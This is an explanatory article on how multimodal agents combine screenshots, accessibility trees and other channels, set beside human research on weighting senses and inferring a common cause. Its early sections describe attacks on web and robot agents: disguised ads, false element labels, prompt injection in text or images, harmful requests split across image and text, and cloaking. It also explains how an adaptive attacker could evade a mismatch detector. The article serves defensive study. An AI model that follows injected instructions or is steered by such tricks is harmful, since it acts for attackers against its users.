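# Reliability-weighted fusion and cross-modal conflict detection in multimodal agents

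## What a multimodal agent takes in and how it can be deceived

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and screenshots, and acts on it. Some of these agents shop or fill in forms through a web browser, while others operate a phone or a robot arm. A channel is a route by which information reaches the agent, and two channels often carry information about the same thing. For example, a button on a web page appears as pixels in a screenshot and as a line in the page's code. People also get information from two channels when they see and feel the same object, and psychologists have worked out in some detail how people combine the two senses and when they stop combining them. Researchers in AI security have not settled whether agents should do the same, or whether disagreement between channels is a usable sign of attack.

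*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), a test of how easily agents fall for manipulative web design, inserts an advertisement that looks like a second checkout button into the live starbucks.com site. An agent ordering there for its user receives both a screenshot and a list of page elements. In the screenshot, the word "Advertisement" appears in small type above the fake button. In the list, the word is missing and the button looks like any other. The agent has to decide what to believe about the button and whether to click it or look again first.

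Trusting one channel throughout does not solve the problem. In the same test, agents that worked from screenshots alone avoided disguised advertisements 84% of the time. Agents built on Browser Use, a program that also passes page elements to the model, avoided them between 45% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. The Browser Use agents did better on pop-up advertisements, avoiding at least 93% of them, compared with 66% for the screenshot-only agents, perhaps because the element list included close buttons that were hard to see on screen. None of the differences between pairs of agents on a single type of trick was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the explanations rest on the researchers' reading of individual runs. The figures are only weak evidence that each channel can hold details the other lacks.

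### How pictures and text become one sequence

The model inside such an agent is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. An ordinary language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A VLM also turns images into lists of numbers, of the same length as those for tokens, so that images and text fit into one sequence.

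The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a common design. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. The language model processes visual and text tokens together, in the order the text and images arrived. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs read long texts in image form, calculates the number of visual tokens for this family as the image's height times its width in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A line of small print may be a third as tall as the area one token covers.

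Other designs do this differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) converts a picture into codes from a fixed list and adds those codes to the model's vocabulary, much like new words. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that has no vision encoder and maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model with one matrix multiplication. The other Gemma 4 models keep the encoder and let the operator limit each image to between 70 and 1,120 tokens, so this setting can change the amount of visual detail sixteenfold.

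Once the visual tokens are in place, the language model handles them like any others. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors of an earlier Qwen model as entering the context like the embedding (the list of numbers) of any other token, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that the only difference from ordinary language modelling is the presence of vision tokens. None of these designs has a separate step that estimates how noisy each channel is. Markers in the sequence can show where an image begins or which words came from the user, but the model has to learn from its training data how to interpret them. Any tendency to favour the clearer channel also has to be learned from that data.

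### What the agent observes at each step

An agent receives an instruction and an observation, chooses an action, receives a new observation, and chooses again. A web agent can observe a page in three forms: the raw HTML, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows all three side by side for an early Wikipedia front page. The accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on a screen, which browsers maintain for screen readers and similar aids. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which lets Claude models work in a browser, a line of this text looks like *button "Search" [ref_4]*.

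The tag at the end of that line matters because the agent uses these channels to act as well as to perceive. Claude can click either on "ref_4", which the software matches to an element in the page, or at a pixel position in the screenshot. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a correct screenshot and a false label in the page's structure, changing only the form in which the model had to give its action. The model followed the false label in 11% of cases when it answered with a screen position and in 98% when it answered with the element's text. An agent may therefore read the screenshot correctly and still act on the wrong element, because its action goes through the corrupted channel.

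A tree often takes fewer resources to process than a screenshot, and a reference to an element still works when the page's layout shifts. But many websites fall short of accessibility guidelines, as *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out, and a tree may not show which element lies on top of another. *Building Browser Agents* therefore combines the two. On desktops and phones, the trend is towards screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* works from screenshots and coordinates. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on six platforms including Windows, iOS and the web, supports screenshots, trees or both, but its main experiments used screenshots because trees can be incomplete or missing. An agent without the tree has no conflict between the two to resolve, but it also can't notice, for example, a link whose hidden address differs from its visible label.

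Robots have even more input channels. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines the observation at time *t* as one image per camera, the instruction in words, and the proprioceptive state, meaning the robot's measurements of its own joints and grippers. *CogACT2* (2026), a model for robot manipulation, takes four images by default: current views from the main camera and both wrist cameras, plus the main camera's view from one second earlier. On the two-armed robot in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the proprioceptive state is 14 numbers, and software shrinks each camera image from 480 by 640 pixels to 224 by 224, about a sixth as many.

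### Why channels disagree

Shrinking an image is one source of noise, the scatter that any measurement has even when nothing is wrong with the instrument. Small text in a reduced screenshot may be illegible, so Anthropic gives the model a zoom action that returns one region at full resolution. The usual measure of noise is the variance of a channel's estimate, and the estimate's reliability is the inverse of that variance.

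Honest errors, unlike random noise, do not average out. A developer may attach a hidden label to a button and later change only the visible one. The page's structure may also have no useful entry for content that is drawn as a picture or embedded from another site. Zhang and colleagues collected 225 elements from 38 live, unaltered websites where the text in the page's structure disagreed with the text on screen.

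Some of those elements were merely out of date. If a price ticker or clock updates after software captures the page's structure but before it takes the screenshot, the screenshot shows a newer value, though both channels were correct when captured. Sample code from OpenAI also checks that a control is still in place just before clicking it, because the page may have changed since the click was approved.

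The remaining cause is manipulation, where somebody arranges the disagreement or benefits from it. Manipulation can look exactly like honest error. In one test case that Zhang and colleagues built, the highlighted control on a travel page is labelled "Reservations" in the screenshot but "Budget Truck" in the edited structure. A careless developer could have produced the same page. An agent cannot identify the cause from the mismatch alone, although the sensible response depends on it. More measurement helps against noise and a fresh capture helps against staleness, but an attacker may well be able to corrupt the fresh capture too.

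### Kinds of manipulation

Adversarial perturbations are small pixel changes that make a model misread an image while a person notices little or nothing. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that misinterprets a stop sign. It also covers attacks on the sensors themselves, such as false signals and jamming. Misleading words inside an image exploit the model's ability to read. For example, a sign that names the wrong contents of a box can lead the model to answer incorrectly even when the actual contents are visible.

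In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. The instructions can be in a page's text or in an image, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows them even when they conflict with the user's. A harmful request can also be split between an image and text, such as a picture of a dangerous object and a harmless-looking question about how to make "this". Neither part has to contain anything alarming, and the two do not contradict each other.

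Shopping sites can use simpler tricks, only some of which make the agent's input channels disagree. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave agents a screenshot and an accessibility tree and altered the shop. When they redirected a link to another address, the screenshot did not change and only the tree exposed the redirect. When they raised the checkout total to 120% of the correct amount, the page displayed the false total, so an agent had to compare it with the item prices to notice the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, consistently missed both changes, even with explicit safety rules in its prompt.

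A website can also deceive an agent by serving it a different page from the one its user would get, a practice called *cloaking*. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that when a visitor identified itself as ChatGPT's agent, 74% of 10,000 leading sites returned the same page as for a normal browser, 21% refused the visit and 5% returned an altered page. Not every altered page is hostile, but comparing a hostile page's text with its screenshot may not expose it, because the two may match perfectly even though the page differs from the one the user would see.

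This kind of deception does more harm when the target is an agent than when it is a chatbot. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to change its environment through tools, and notes that a series of actions can cause harm even if the agent had permission to take each one.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

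The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks on an agent in a calendar application succeeded in 9 of 104 attempts (8.7%) when it received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) when it also received a screenshot. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Shi and colleagues count only runs in which the agent reached the trick, because an agent that failed before the checkout would otherwise look safe.

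A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign pages score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.6, the detector catches two attacks and flags no benign pages. If the agent refuses every flagged page and the remaining attack works, the attack success rate is 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three attacks but also flags one benign page, which raises the false positive rate to 33%.

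AUROC summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

All these figures depend on the attacks in the sample. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. If a detector compares a button's label in the tree with its label on screen, such an attacker would try to change both labels together. A score measured on attacks that changed only one label would then be a poor guide to how well the detector performs.

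### Weighting channels and raising an alarm

When two channels disagree, an agent can combine their estimates, and it can separately check whether the disagreement is suspiciously large. Suppose it needs the horizontal position of a button. The tree puts the button at 400 pixels, give or take 2, and the agent's reading of the screenshot puts it at 412, give or take 4. Reliability-weighted fusion weights each estimate in proportion to its reliability, here 0.8 and 0.2, giving about 402. A consistency check uses the same numbers to test whether 12 pixels is more than the normal difference between two channels of this quality that had not been tampered with, and raises an alarm if it is.

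The difference shows when the gap is large. If the screenshot reading were 600, fusion with the same weights would give 440, which matches neither channel's position for the button. Forced fusion means combining signals however far apart they are, without checking whether they have the same source. Labels are harder to fuse because there is no midpoint between "Reservations" and "Budget Truck". Weighting can then only set how strongly the agent favours one channel. A check can still detect that the two conflict, but it does not by itself determine which is right, or whether the agent should look again, ask the user or stop.

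Three views of what an agent should do follow from this. The first is that it should weight its channels by reliability, giving more weight to whichever is more precise in the current situation. The second is that it should compare its channels before acting and treat disagreement as a warning of a possible attack. The third is that it should judge information by where it comes from and who could have written it, whether or not the channels agree.

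## How people weight their senses by reliability

Human perception is a model for the proposal that an agent should weight its channels by reliability. Many psychologists originally believed that one sense, usually sight, simply overrules another. As Scientific American describes, people who touch a straight rod while viewing it through a prism that makes it look curved report that it feels curved too.

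For size, the standard evidence came from an experiment that Rock and Victor published in 1964, described by Hershberger and Misceo (1996) in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*. People held a 25 mm plastic square through a silk cloth that hid their hand, and looked at it for five seconds through a lens that made it appear much smaller. In trials without touch, people judged the square to be 15.8 mm wide. Those who had both seen and held it then felt through a set of unseen squares to find a match. They picked one of 16.2 mm on average, and had noticed nothing unusual. Rock and Victor concluded that when sight and touch conflict in this way, sight almost completely determines what people perceive.

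Hershberger and Misceo doubted this, because the participants may not have attended to what they felt and may just have looked for a square as large as the one they remembered seeing. In one of their own experiments, eight students examined squares that averaged 50 mm by touch and 25 mm through the lens, and learned only afterwards whether to find a match by touch or by eye. The matches averaged 43.2 mm by touch and 34.6 mm by eye. Both averages fell between the felt and seen sizes, so neither sense had fully determined the match. Heller had already reported in 1983 that touch dominates judgements of shape when vision is blurred. Sight may therefore usually dominate because it is more precise than touch in ordinary conditions.

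### The rule for combining two estimates

Suppose sight and touch give estimates x₁ and x₂ of an object's height. Assume that each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, that the two errors are independent, and that they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Any weighted average w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose weights add up to 1 is then also right on average, so the only question is which weights make it least noisy. The variance of the average is

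w₁²σ₁² + (1 − w₁)²σ₂²

A large w₁ lets in too much noise from the first sense and a small w₁ too much from the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives w₁σ₁² = (1 − w₁)σ₂², and therefore

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Since 1/σ² is the reliability of an estimate, each sense gets a weight equal to its share of the total reliability. Putting these weights back into the variance gives

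combined variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two senses' reliabilities, so the combined estimate is always less noisy than the better sense alone. Psychologists usually call the rule *maximum likelihood estimation* because, with Gaussian noise, the weighted average is also the height that makes the two observed estimates most probable.

Suppose sight gives a height of 50 mm with a standard deviation σ of 2 mm, and touch gives 55 mm with a σ of 4 mm. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm. Its variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, so its σ is about 1.79 mm, only about 11% lower than with sight alone. The gain is largest when both senses are equally reliable, and even then σ falls only by a factor of √2, or about 29%.

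The weights and the variance do not depend on the 5 mm gap between the two estimates, so σ would be 1.79 mm however wide the gap was. Without a further check, the rule therefore combines the estimates even when they conflict, which is called forced fusion. Experimenters who test the rule try to keep participants convinced that both senses are measuring the same object.

### Seeing and feeling the height of a bar

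Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule on sight and touch in 2002, and Ernst reviews the experiment in *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (2006). Four people judged the height of a simulated bar. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, reflected in a mirror that hid their hand, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. The experimenters could therefore set the seen and felt heights separately.

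They began by measuring how noisy each sense was alone. On each trial a participant saw or felt two bars in turn, for one second each, and said which was taller. One bar was always 55 mm high and the other varied. The discrimination threshold is the extra height at which a participant calls the second bar taller 84% of the time. It equals √2 times the σ of a single estimate, because both bars contribute noise. For touch, the threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or nearly 5 mm. The experimenters varied the visual threshold by scattering the dots at random in depth. As the scatter grew from nothing to twice the depth of the step between the bar and its background, the threshold rose from 4% to 20% of the bar's height. From measurements like these, Ernst calculates that sight should receive a weight of 0.78 with no added noise, then 0.75, 0.48 and 0.16 at the three higher noise levels.

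The participants then saw and felt the bars at the same time. On each trial, the seen and felt heights of one bar could differ by 3 or 6 mm, while those of the other always agreed. The weights were calculated from the height at which the agreeing bar seemed as tall as the conflicting one. Suppose a bar with a seen height of 58 mm and a felt height of 52 mm seems as tall as an agreeing bar of 56.7 mm. That is 78% of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so sight has a weight of 0.78. When asked at the end, no participant reported noticing the conflicts.

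The observed weights were close to the predicted ones and shifted smoothly from mostly sight to mostly touch as visual noise increased. This is a demanding test because the predictions came entirely from single-sense trials, with no free parameters. The experimenters also mixed the noise levels at random and gave no feedback, so participants could not have relied on one learned set of weights. They must have set the weights anew within the second that each bar was present.

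People could show the predicted weights without combining their senses. Ernst points out that somebody who switched between senses, using sight alone in 80% of trials and touch alone in the other 20%, would get the same weights. This person's answers would match the rule's prediction on average, but they would be noisier. With the σ values from the example above (2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch) and no conflict between the senses, switching gives a variance of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, and so a σ of about 2.5 mm, which is worse than the 2 mm from sight alone. Only somebody who uses both senses on the same trial can get below 2 mm. Evidence for the rule therefore has to include a gain in precision over the better single sense as well as weights that track reliability.

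Ernst and Banks found this gain too. It should have been easiest to see at the second-highest noise level, where sight and touch were almost equally reliable and the rule predicts a threshold about 28% below that of the better sense. The combined thresholds were close to the predictions at all four levels. The experiment had only four participants. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than about 11%, so it provides little evidence about larger conflicts. Ernst and Banks expected that people might discount one sense if the gap were wider.

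They also suggested how a brain could follow the rule without calculating a variance. Each neuron in a visual group would respond most to a particular height, and a similar group would do the same for touch. A clear view produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual group, while a noisy view spreads the activity out. Multiplying the two groups' patterns, height by height, produces a new peak that lies closer to the narrower one. Vision-language models have no separate step for estimating noise, but this mechanism suggests they may still weight images and text by reliability.

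### Locating a flash and a click

When a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth, sight appears to determine where people hear the sound. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested whether this effect also depends on how reliable each sense is. If it does, blurring an image enough should let sound determine where people see it.

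Alais and Burr showed participants brief blobs of light on a large screen and played clicks from loudspeakers at its edges. A tiny difference in each click's arrival time at the two ears made it seem to come from a particular direction. Participants compared two flashes or two clicks and said which was further to the left. From one typical participant's answers, Alais and Burr estimated a σ of about 1 degree for the smallest blobs, about 6 degrees for the clicks, and about 20 degrees for the largest blobs.

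Next, Alais and Burr presented a flash and a click together and asked people to imagine a ball hitting the screen. In some presentations they moved the flash up to 5 degrees to one side of the centre and the click equally far to the other. People placed the event near the flash when the blobs were small, as in ordinary ventriloquism, about halfway between the flash and the click when they were medium, and near the click when they were largest. These positions were close to the predictions, which again came only from the single-sense trials.

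The evidence for a gain in precision was weaker. Alais and Burr tested six participants, including Alais, with blobs about as hard to locate as the click, the condition in which the gain should be largest. Thresholds for the blob and click together were lower than the average of the two single-sense thresholds by a factor of 1.425, very near the predicted 1.414. The group also did significantly better with both senses than with each person's better sense alone, which is the more important comparison. But the probabilities that Alais and Burr list show a significant individual gain for only one participant, although their text counts two. The measurements fit the rule but are too rough to exclude moderate departures from it.

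The experiment also shows why the older belief in visual dominance seemed right for so long. Alais and Burr had to blur the light over about 60 degrees before sound dominated, which is enough blur to make most scenes unrecognizable. Their clicks were unusually hard to locate, and they estimate that 10 degrees of blur would probably be enough with natural hearing, but that is still far blurrier than normal eyesight.

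Sight becomes briefly unreliable when people move their eyes quickly, and they tend to misplace a flash that appears around that time. *Fusion of visual and auditory stimuli during saccades* (2007) used this to test the reliability-weighting rule without blurring anything. Sight dominated while people held their gaze still. Around an eye movement, sound gained weight and drew the perceived position of the flash back towards its true location. The rule predicted both the perceived positions and the improvement in precision well. People therefore seem to adjust to noise from their own visual system as well as noise an experimenter adds to a picture.

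### Where people fall short of the ideal

Other experiments have found that people adjust their weights in the right direction but still trust sight too much. Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, had ten people locate a bump in a three-dimensional dot pattern and a burst of noise, with the bump 1.5 degrees to the left of centre and the sound 1.5 degrees to the right. They scattered between 10% and 62% of the dots at random depths. The weight on sight fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5 as the scatter increased, but at each level it stayed higher than the rule predicted.

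Battaglia and colleagues could account for this by assuming that people have a prior, a belief held before seeing the stimulus, that vision is precise. Someone with this prior underestimates how noisy a bad image is and so gives it too much weight. The explanation is plausible because sight is usually the better guide to location. But Battaglia and colleagues chose the strength of the prior to fit the data it was meant to explain, and they acknowledge that a proper test would use the fitted prior to predict judgements in a different setting.

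In their own paper, Alais and Burr raised some valid objections to this finding. Battaglia and colleagues did not report whether using both senses improved precision, and they always displaced the light to the left and the sound to the right, which could have led people to recalibrate one sense against the other. Alais and Burr also say that the earlier study asked for judgements of depth and presented the two events to be compared simultaneously, but in the published procedure people made left-or-right judgements about two events half a second apart. The most important difference between the studies may be that Alais and Burr trained their participants extensively to locate the clicks. They thought it reasonable to encourage people to trust the sense they normally neglect.

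A much larger experiment partly supports both sides. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) repeated the flash-and-click task with 36 untrained people, registering their methods and analysis before collecting data. They adjusted the size of the flash for each person until it was about as hard to locate as the sound, and analysed up to 2,600 trials per person. The gain in precision was almost exactly what the rule predicts, and 24 of the 36 participants showed it individually. But as a group, participants gave sight significantly more weight than its reliability justified, and 20 did so individually.

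People can have the wrong weights and still have nearly perfect precision, because precision changes very little around the best weights. If two senses are equally reliable, each should get a weight of 0.5. Somebody who gives sight 0.6 instead ends up with a σ only 2% above the minimum, a difference that few experiments could detect. The same error moves the perceived position by a tenth of the gap between flash and sound, which is easier to measure. Meijer and colleagues designed their study to detect an error in the weights as small as about 0.06. Because the loss of precision is so small, modest overweighting does little harm as long as both senses are measuring the same thing and neither is far off.

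Meijer and colleagues offer three explanations for the bias towards sight. People may have a lifelong prior in favour of sight, as Battaglia and colleagues proposed. A sound may also sharpen vision, for instance by making people more alert, which would make sight more reliable in the combined trials than in the vision-only trials. Meijer and colleagues favour the third explanation, that people were not always sure the flash and the sound had the same source, and relied on sight when they doubted it. Seven participants volunteered that they had done this. But the bias was also significant among the 23 people who never noticed any separation, so conscious doubt can't fully explain it.

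The problem extends beyond sight and sound. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* cites eight studies in which people gave one cue too much weight, but notes that such studies could not distinguish a wrong strategy from the right one carried out imprecisely. One study that Meijer and colleagues cite, with Burr and Banks among its authors, found that people rely too much on hearing when they judge how long an interval lasts. Rahnev and Denison reviewed suboptimal perception more broadly in 2018. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) found experimentally that people choosing between several alternatives lose most of the information in their sensory representation before they reach a decision. Their experiments did not involve combining senses, but they count against a general presumption that perception is close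 to optimal.

Defenders of the rule make narrower claims for it. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* still treats it as a good description of how people locate sights and sounds that are close together. Alais and Burr (2019) call it an excellent model, but only once the senses have calibrated against each other. Both positions are compatible with Meijer and colleagues' results if "good" means approximately right. On the evidence so far, people give a sense more weight when it is more reliable and gain precision from a second sense, but untrained people also favour the sense that usually serves them better.

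### Bias, attention and judgement

The condition about calibration matters because reliability measures only scatter. In the example with the 50 mm and 55 mm estimates, suppose sight consistently reads 3 mm too low. Its σ is still 2 mm, so it keeps its weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is on average 2.4 mm too low. This error is larger than the combined σ of 1.79 mm, which does not reflect it. Under this rule, a precise sense with a constant error can make the combined estimate less accurate than a noisy sense that is right on average.

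People make systematic errors when locating things by sight or hearing. Odegaard, Wozny and Shams (2015), in *Biases in Visual, Auditory, and Audiovisual Perception of Space*, asked 384 people to point out flashes and bursts of noise at five positions with an on-screen cursor. On average, people placed flashes too close to the centre and sounds too far from it. When a flash and a sound came from the same place and people combined them, they still placed them too close to the centre, but by less than with sight alone. Combining helped because the two errors were in opposite directions. If both senses had erred in the same direction, no weights between 0 and 1 could have removed the error.

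The rule also does not account for people's goals. *Reliability-Weighted Integration of Audiovisual Signals Can Be Modulated by Top-down Attention* reports that attention can change how people weight sight and sound. The students who matched squares for Hershberger and Misceo gave different answers by touch and by eye after examining the same object, even though they did not know in advance which way they would have to answer. They evidently kept something of both impressions rather than merging them into a single size. However, the lens had halved the square's apparent width, a far greater conflict than Ernst and Banks used.

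Nearly all this evidence concerns quantities that can sensibly be averaged, such as height, position and duration. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts it with research on more deliberate judgements. For example, when people guess somebody's occupation from a description, they tend to ignore how common each occupation is. An agent choosing between a label in a page's code and a different label on the screen arguably faces a more deliberate judgement too, so the experiments on bars and flashes are weaker evidence for how people would handle it.

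## How people decide whether two signals belong together

Combining two estimates makes sense only if both describe the same thing. Suppose a cyclist sees a van straight ahead and hears an engine 20 degrees to the right. If σ is 2 degrees for sight and 6 degrees for hearing, reliability weighting gives sight a weight of 0.9 and puts the engine only 2 degrees to the right. That is a good estimate if the engine belongs to the van, but if it belongs to a car the cyclist hasn't seen, the estimate is 18 degrees off, and its calculated σ of 1.9 degrees makes it look more reliable than either sense alone.

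The size of the gap between two signals is not enough to tell whether they came from one source or two. Hearing is noisy, so a single source can produce two measurements that differ. Two separate sources can also happen to lie close together. *Causal inference* means judging whether two signals have one source or two before deciding how far to combine them.

### A model of one source or two

In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) modelled this judgement mathematically for a flash and a sound. The observer has two noisy measurements of horizontal position, x₁ from sight and x₂ from hearing, and considers two hypotheses about how they arose.

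- **One cause.** The world contains one source. Its position comes from a Gaussian distribution centred straight ahead, with standard deviation σₚ. Both measurements scatter around that position, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂.
- **Two causes.** The flash and the sound each have their own position, which come independently from the same distribution. Each measurement scatters around its own source.

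Let L₁ be the probability density of the two measurements if there is one cause, and L₂ the density if there are two. Let π be the prior chance of one cause, meaning how often the observer expects a flash and a sound to belong together before measuring either. Bayes' rule then gives the chance P of one cause after the measurements:

P = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₂)

Next, the observer works out where the sound is under each hypothesis. If there is one cause, the best estimate is the reliability-weighted average of x₁, x₂ and the straight-ahead direction, whose reliability is 1/σₚ². If there are two, the flash is irrelevant and the average includes only x₂ and straight ahead. The final estimate mixes the two results:

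sound's position = P × (one-cause estimate) + (1 − P) × (two-cause estimate)

This mixture has the lowest expected squared error. A matching formula applies to the flash. Forced fusion is the special case where π is 1, so the observer never considers a second source.

### A worked example

A simplified version that uses only the gap d between the two measurements shows how the calculation behaves. Take σ₁ = 2 degrees for sight, σ₂ = 6 degrees for sound, σₚ = 12 degrees for the spread of sources, and even prior odds. With one cause, only noise can separate the measurements, so the gap has a variance of 2² + 6² = 40. With two causes, the sources themselves also differ in position, which adds 12² + 12² and brings the variance to 328. The ratio of the two densities is

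L₁/L₂ = √(328/40) × exp[−(d²/2) × (1/40 − 1/328)]

For a gap of 5 degrees, the ratio is 2.86 × 0.76 = 2.18, so the chance that the signals share one cause is 2.18/3.18, or about 69%. For 20 degrees, the ratio falls to 0.036 and the chance to about 3%. Even a gap of zero gives only 74%, because two separate sources are sometimes close together by accident.

The table puts the flash at 0 degrees and the sound at various distances from it. For simplicity, it leaves out the pull towards straight ahead.

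| Measured gap | Chance of one cause | Sound's position if fused | Final estimate | Shift towards the flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 69% | 0.5° | 1.9° | 3.1° |
| 10° | 49% | 1.0° | 5.6° | 4.4° |
| 15° | 20% | 1.5° | 12.4° | 2.6° |
| 20° | 3% | 2.0° | 19.4° | 0.6° |

Under forced fusion the shift would always be 90% of the gap, so it would reach 18 degrees in the last row. Here the shift grows with the gap at first and then almost disappears. Reliability now affects both the weights and how large a gap must be to count as evidence for a second source. If the sound were harder to locate, with a σ of 12 degrees, the probability of one cause would still be 41% at a 20-degree gap.

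The full model also uses the signals' positions. With the same settings, it gives a 61% chance of one cause for a 5-degree gap centred straight ahead, and 82% for a flash at 15 degrees and a sound at 20 degrees. The second probability is higher because two independent sources would rarely both be so far out on the same side.

### How well the model describes people

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 students. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 35 milliseconds while a burst of noise played through headphones, each at one of five positions from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. The students reported where they saw the patch and where they heard the noise. With four fitted numbers (σ₁, σ₂, σₚ and π), the model explained 97% of the variance in how often they chose each position, compared with 56% for forced fusion. When Körding and colleagues fitted it to half the data, it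 still explained 96% of the variance in the other half.

These results are stronger evidence against forced fusion than for this particular mixture. A model in which people never combine the senses also fitted far better than forced fusion, though significantly worse than causal inference. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015) reports the same order in a similar task with five people, with causal inference explaining 82% of the variance, complete separation 79% and forced fusion 61%. Both teams chose the two positions independently, so most pairs did not match, which may have discouraged people from combining the signals. In Körding and colleagues' experiment, only about one pair in five came from the same place, and the fitted value of π was 0.28. With that prior, the 5-degree gap in the worked example would give a 46%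 chance of one cause instead of 69%.

A stronger test used an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and also reported whether it shared a cause with a flash. The model explained 72% of the variance in the reports. It also accounted for a strange result. When people reported two causes, they placed the sound too far from the flash. Körding and colleagues explain this as a selection effect. If the flash is 5 degrees to the right of a central sound, noise makes the sound seem closer to the flash on some trials and further away on others. People mostly report two causes when it seems further away, so the sound's average perceived position on those trials is to the left of its true position.

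Recent work keeps the two hypotheses but revises the assumptions about noise and priors. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, gave 15 people 3,000 trials each across five tasks, some involving one sense and some involving two. They estimated the shapes of the noise and the prior from the data instead of assuming constant noise and a Gaussian prior. Noise was lowest straight ahead, rose steeply to either side and then levelled off. The prior had a sharp central peak on top of a broad spread. A model with these features fitted far better than the standard one.

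Liu, Holland and colleagues also found slightly more support for *probability matching* than for mixing the two estimates, which came second and often did equally well. Under probability matching, a person picks one of the two estimates on each trial, choosing the one-cause estimate with probability P. In the 5-degree example, that person would place the sound at 0.5 degrees on 69% of trials and at 5 degrees on the rest. The average is still 1.9 degrees, as with mixing, so the two strategies are hard to tell apart.

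Their fits also suggest that σ is higher when people use both senses, by about 15% for sight and 58% for hearing. Extra noise of this size can't explain untrained people's bias towards sight in Meijer and colleagues' experiment. If sight and hearing were equally reliable when tested alone, the noise would raise the correct weight on sight from 0.5 to about 0.65, but it would also cut the gain in precision over the better single-sense result from 29% to about 7%. Meijer and colleagues found almost the full gain.

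### Where fusion and causal inference appear in the brain

Rohe and Noppeney's five participants did the task in a brain scanner. They saw a cloud of dots and heard a burst of noise, each at one of four positions, and reported the position of either the dots or the noise. Rohe and Noppeney used each person's answers to calculate four estimates for every combination: sight alone, sound alone, the forced-fusion estimate, and the final causal-inference estimate. They then tested how well patterns of activity in different brain regions predicted each estimate.

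Visual and auditory areas mainly represented the estimate from their own sense. Further along the processing pathway, the back part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top of the brain, mainly represented the forced-fusion estimate. Only the front part of the sulcus mainly represented the estimate that takes account of whether there are one or two causes. The brain therefore seems to compute a fused estimate without first determining whether fusion is appropriate, and to keep the separate estimates available in case it is not.

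The regions differed only in degree, since each carried more than one kind of estimate. The sample was also small, at five people, and participants knew in advance which sense they would have to report, so attention may have contributed to the pattern. Later recordings of electrical brain activity by the same group provide some support. In their review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) describe single-sense estimates appearing first, then fused ones, then those that depend on causal inference. They add that nobody yet knows whether the brain explicitly represents the chance of a common cause or only behaves as if it did.

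### When sight and touch are in different places

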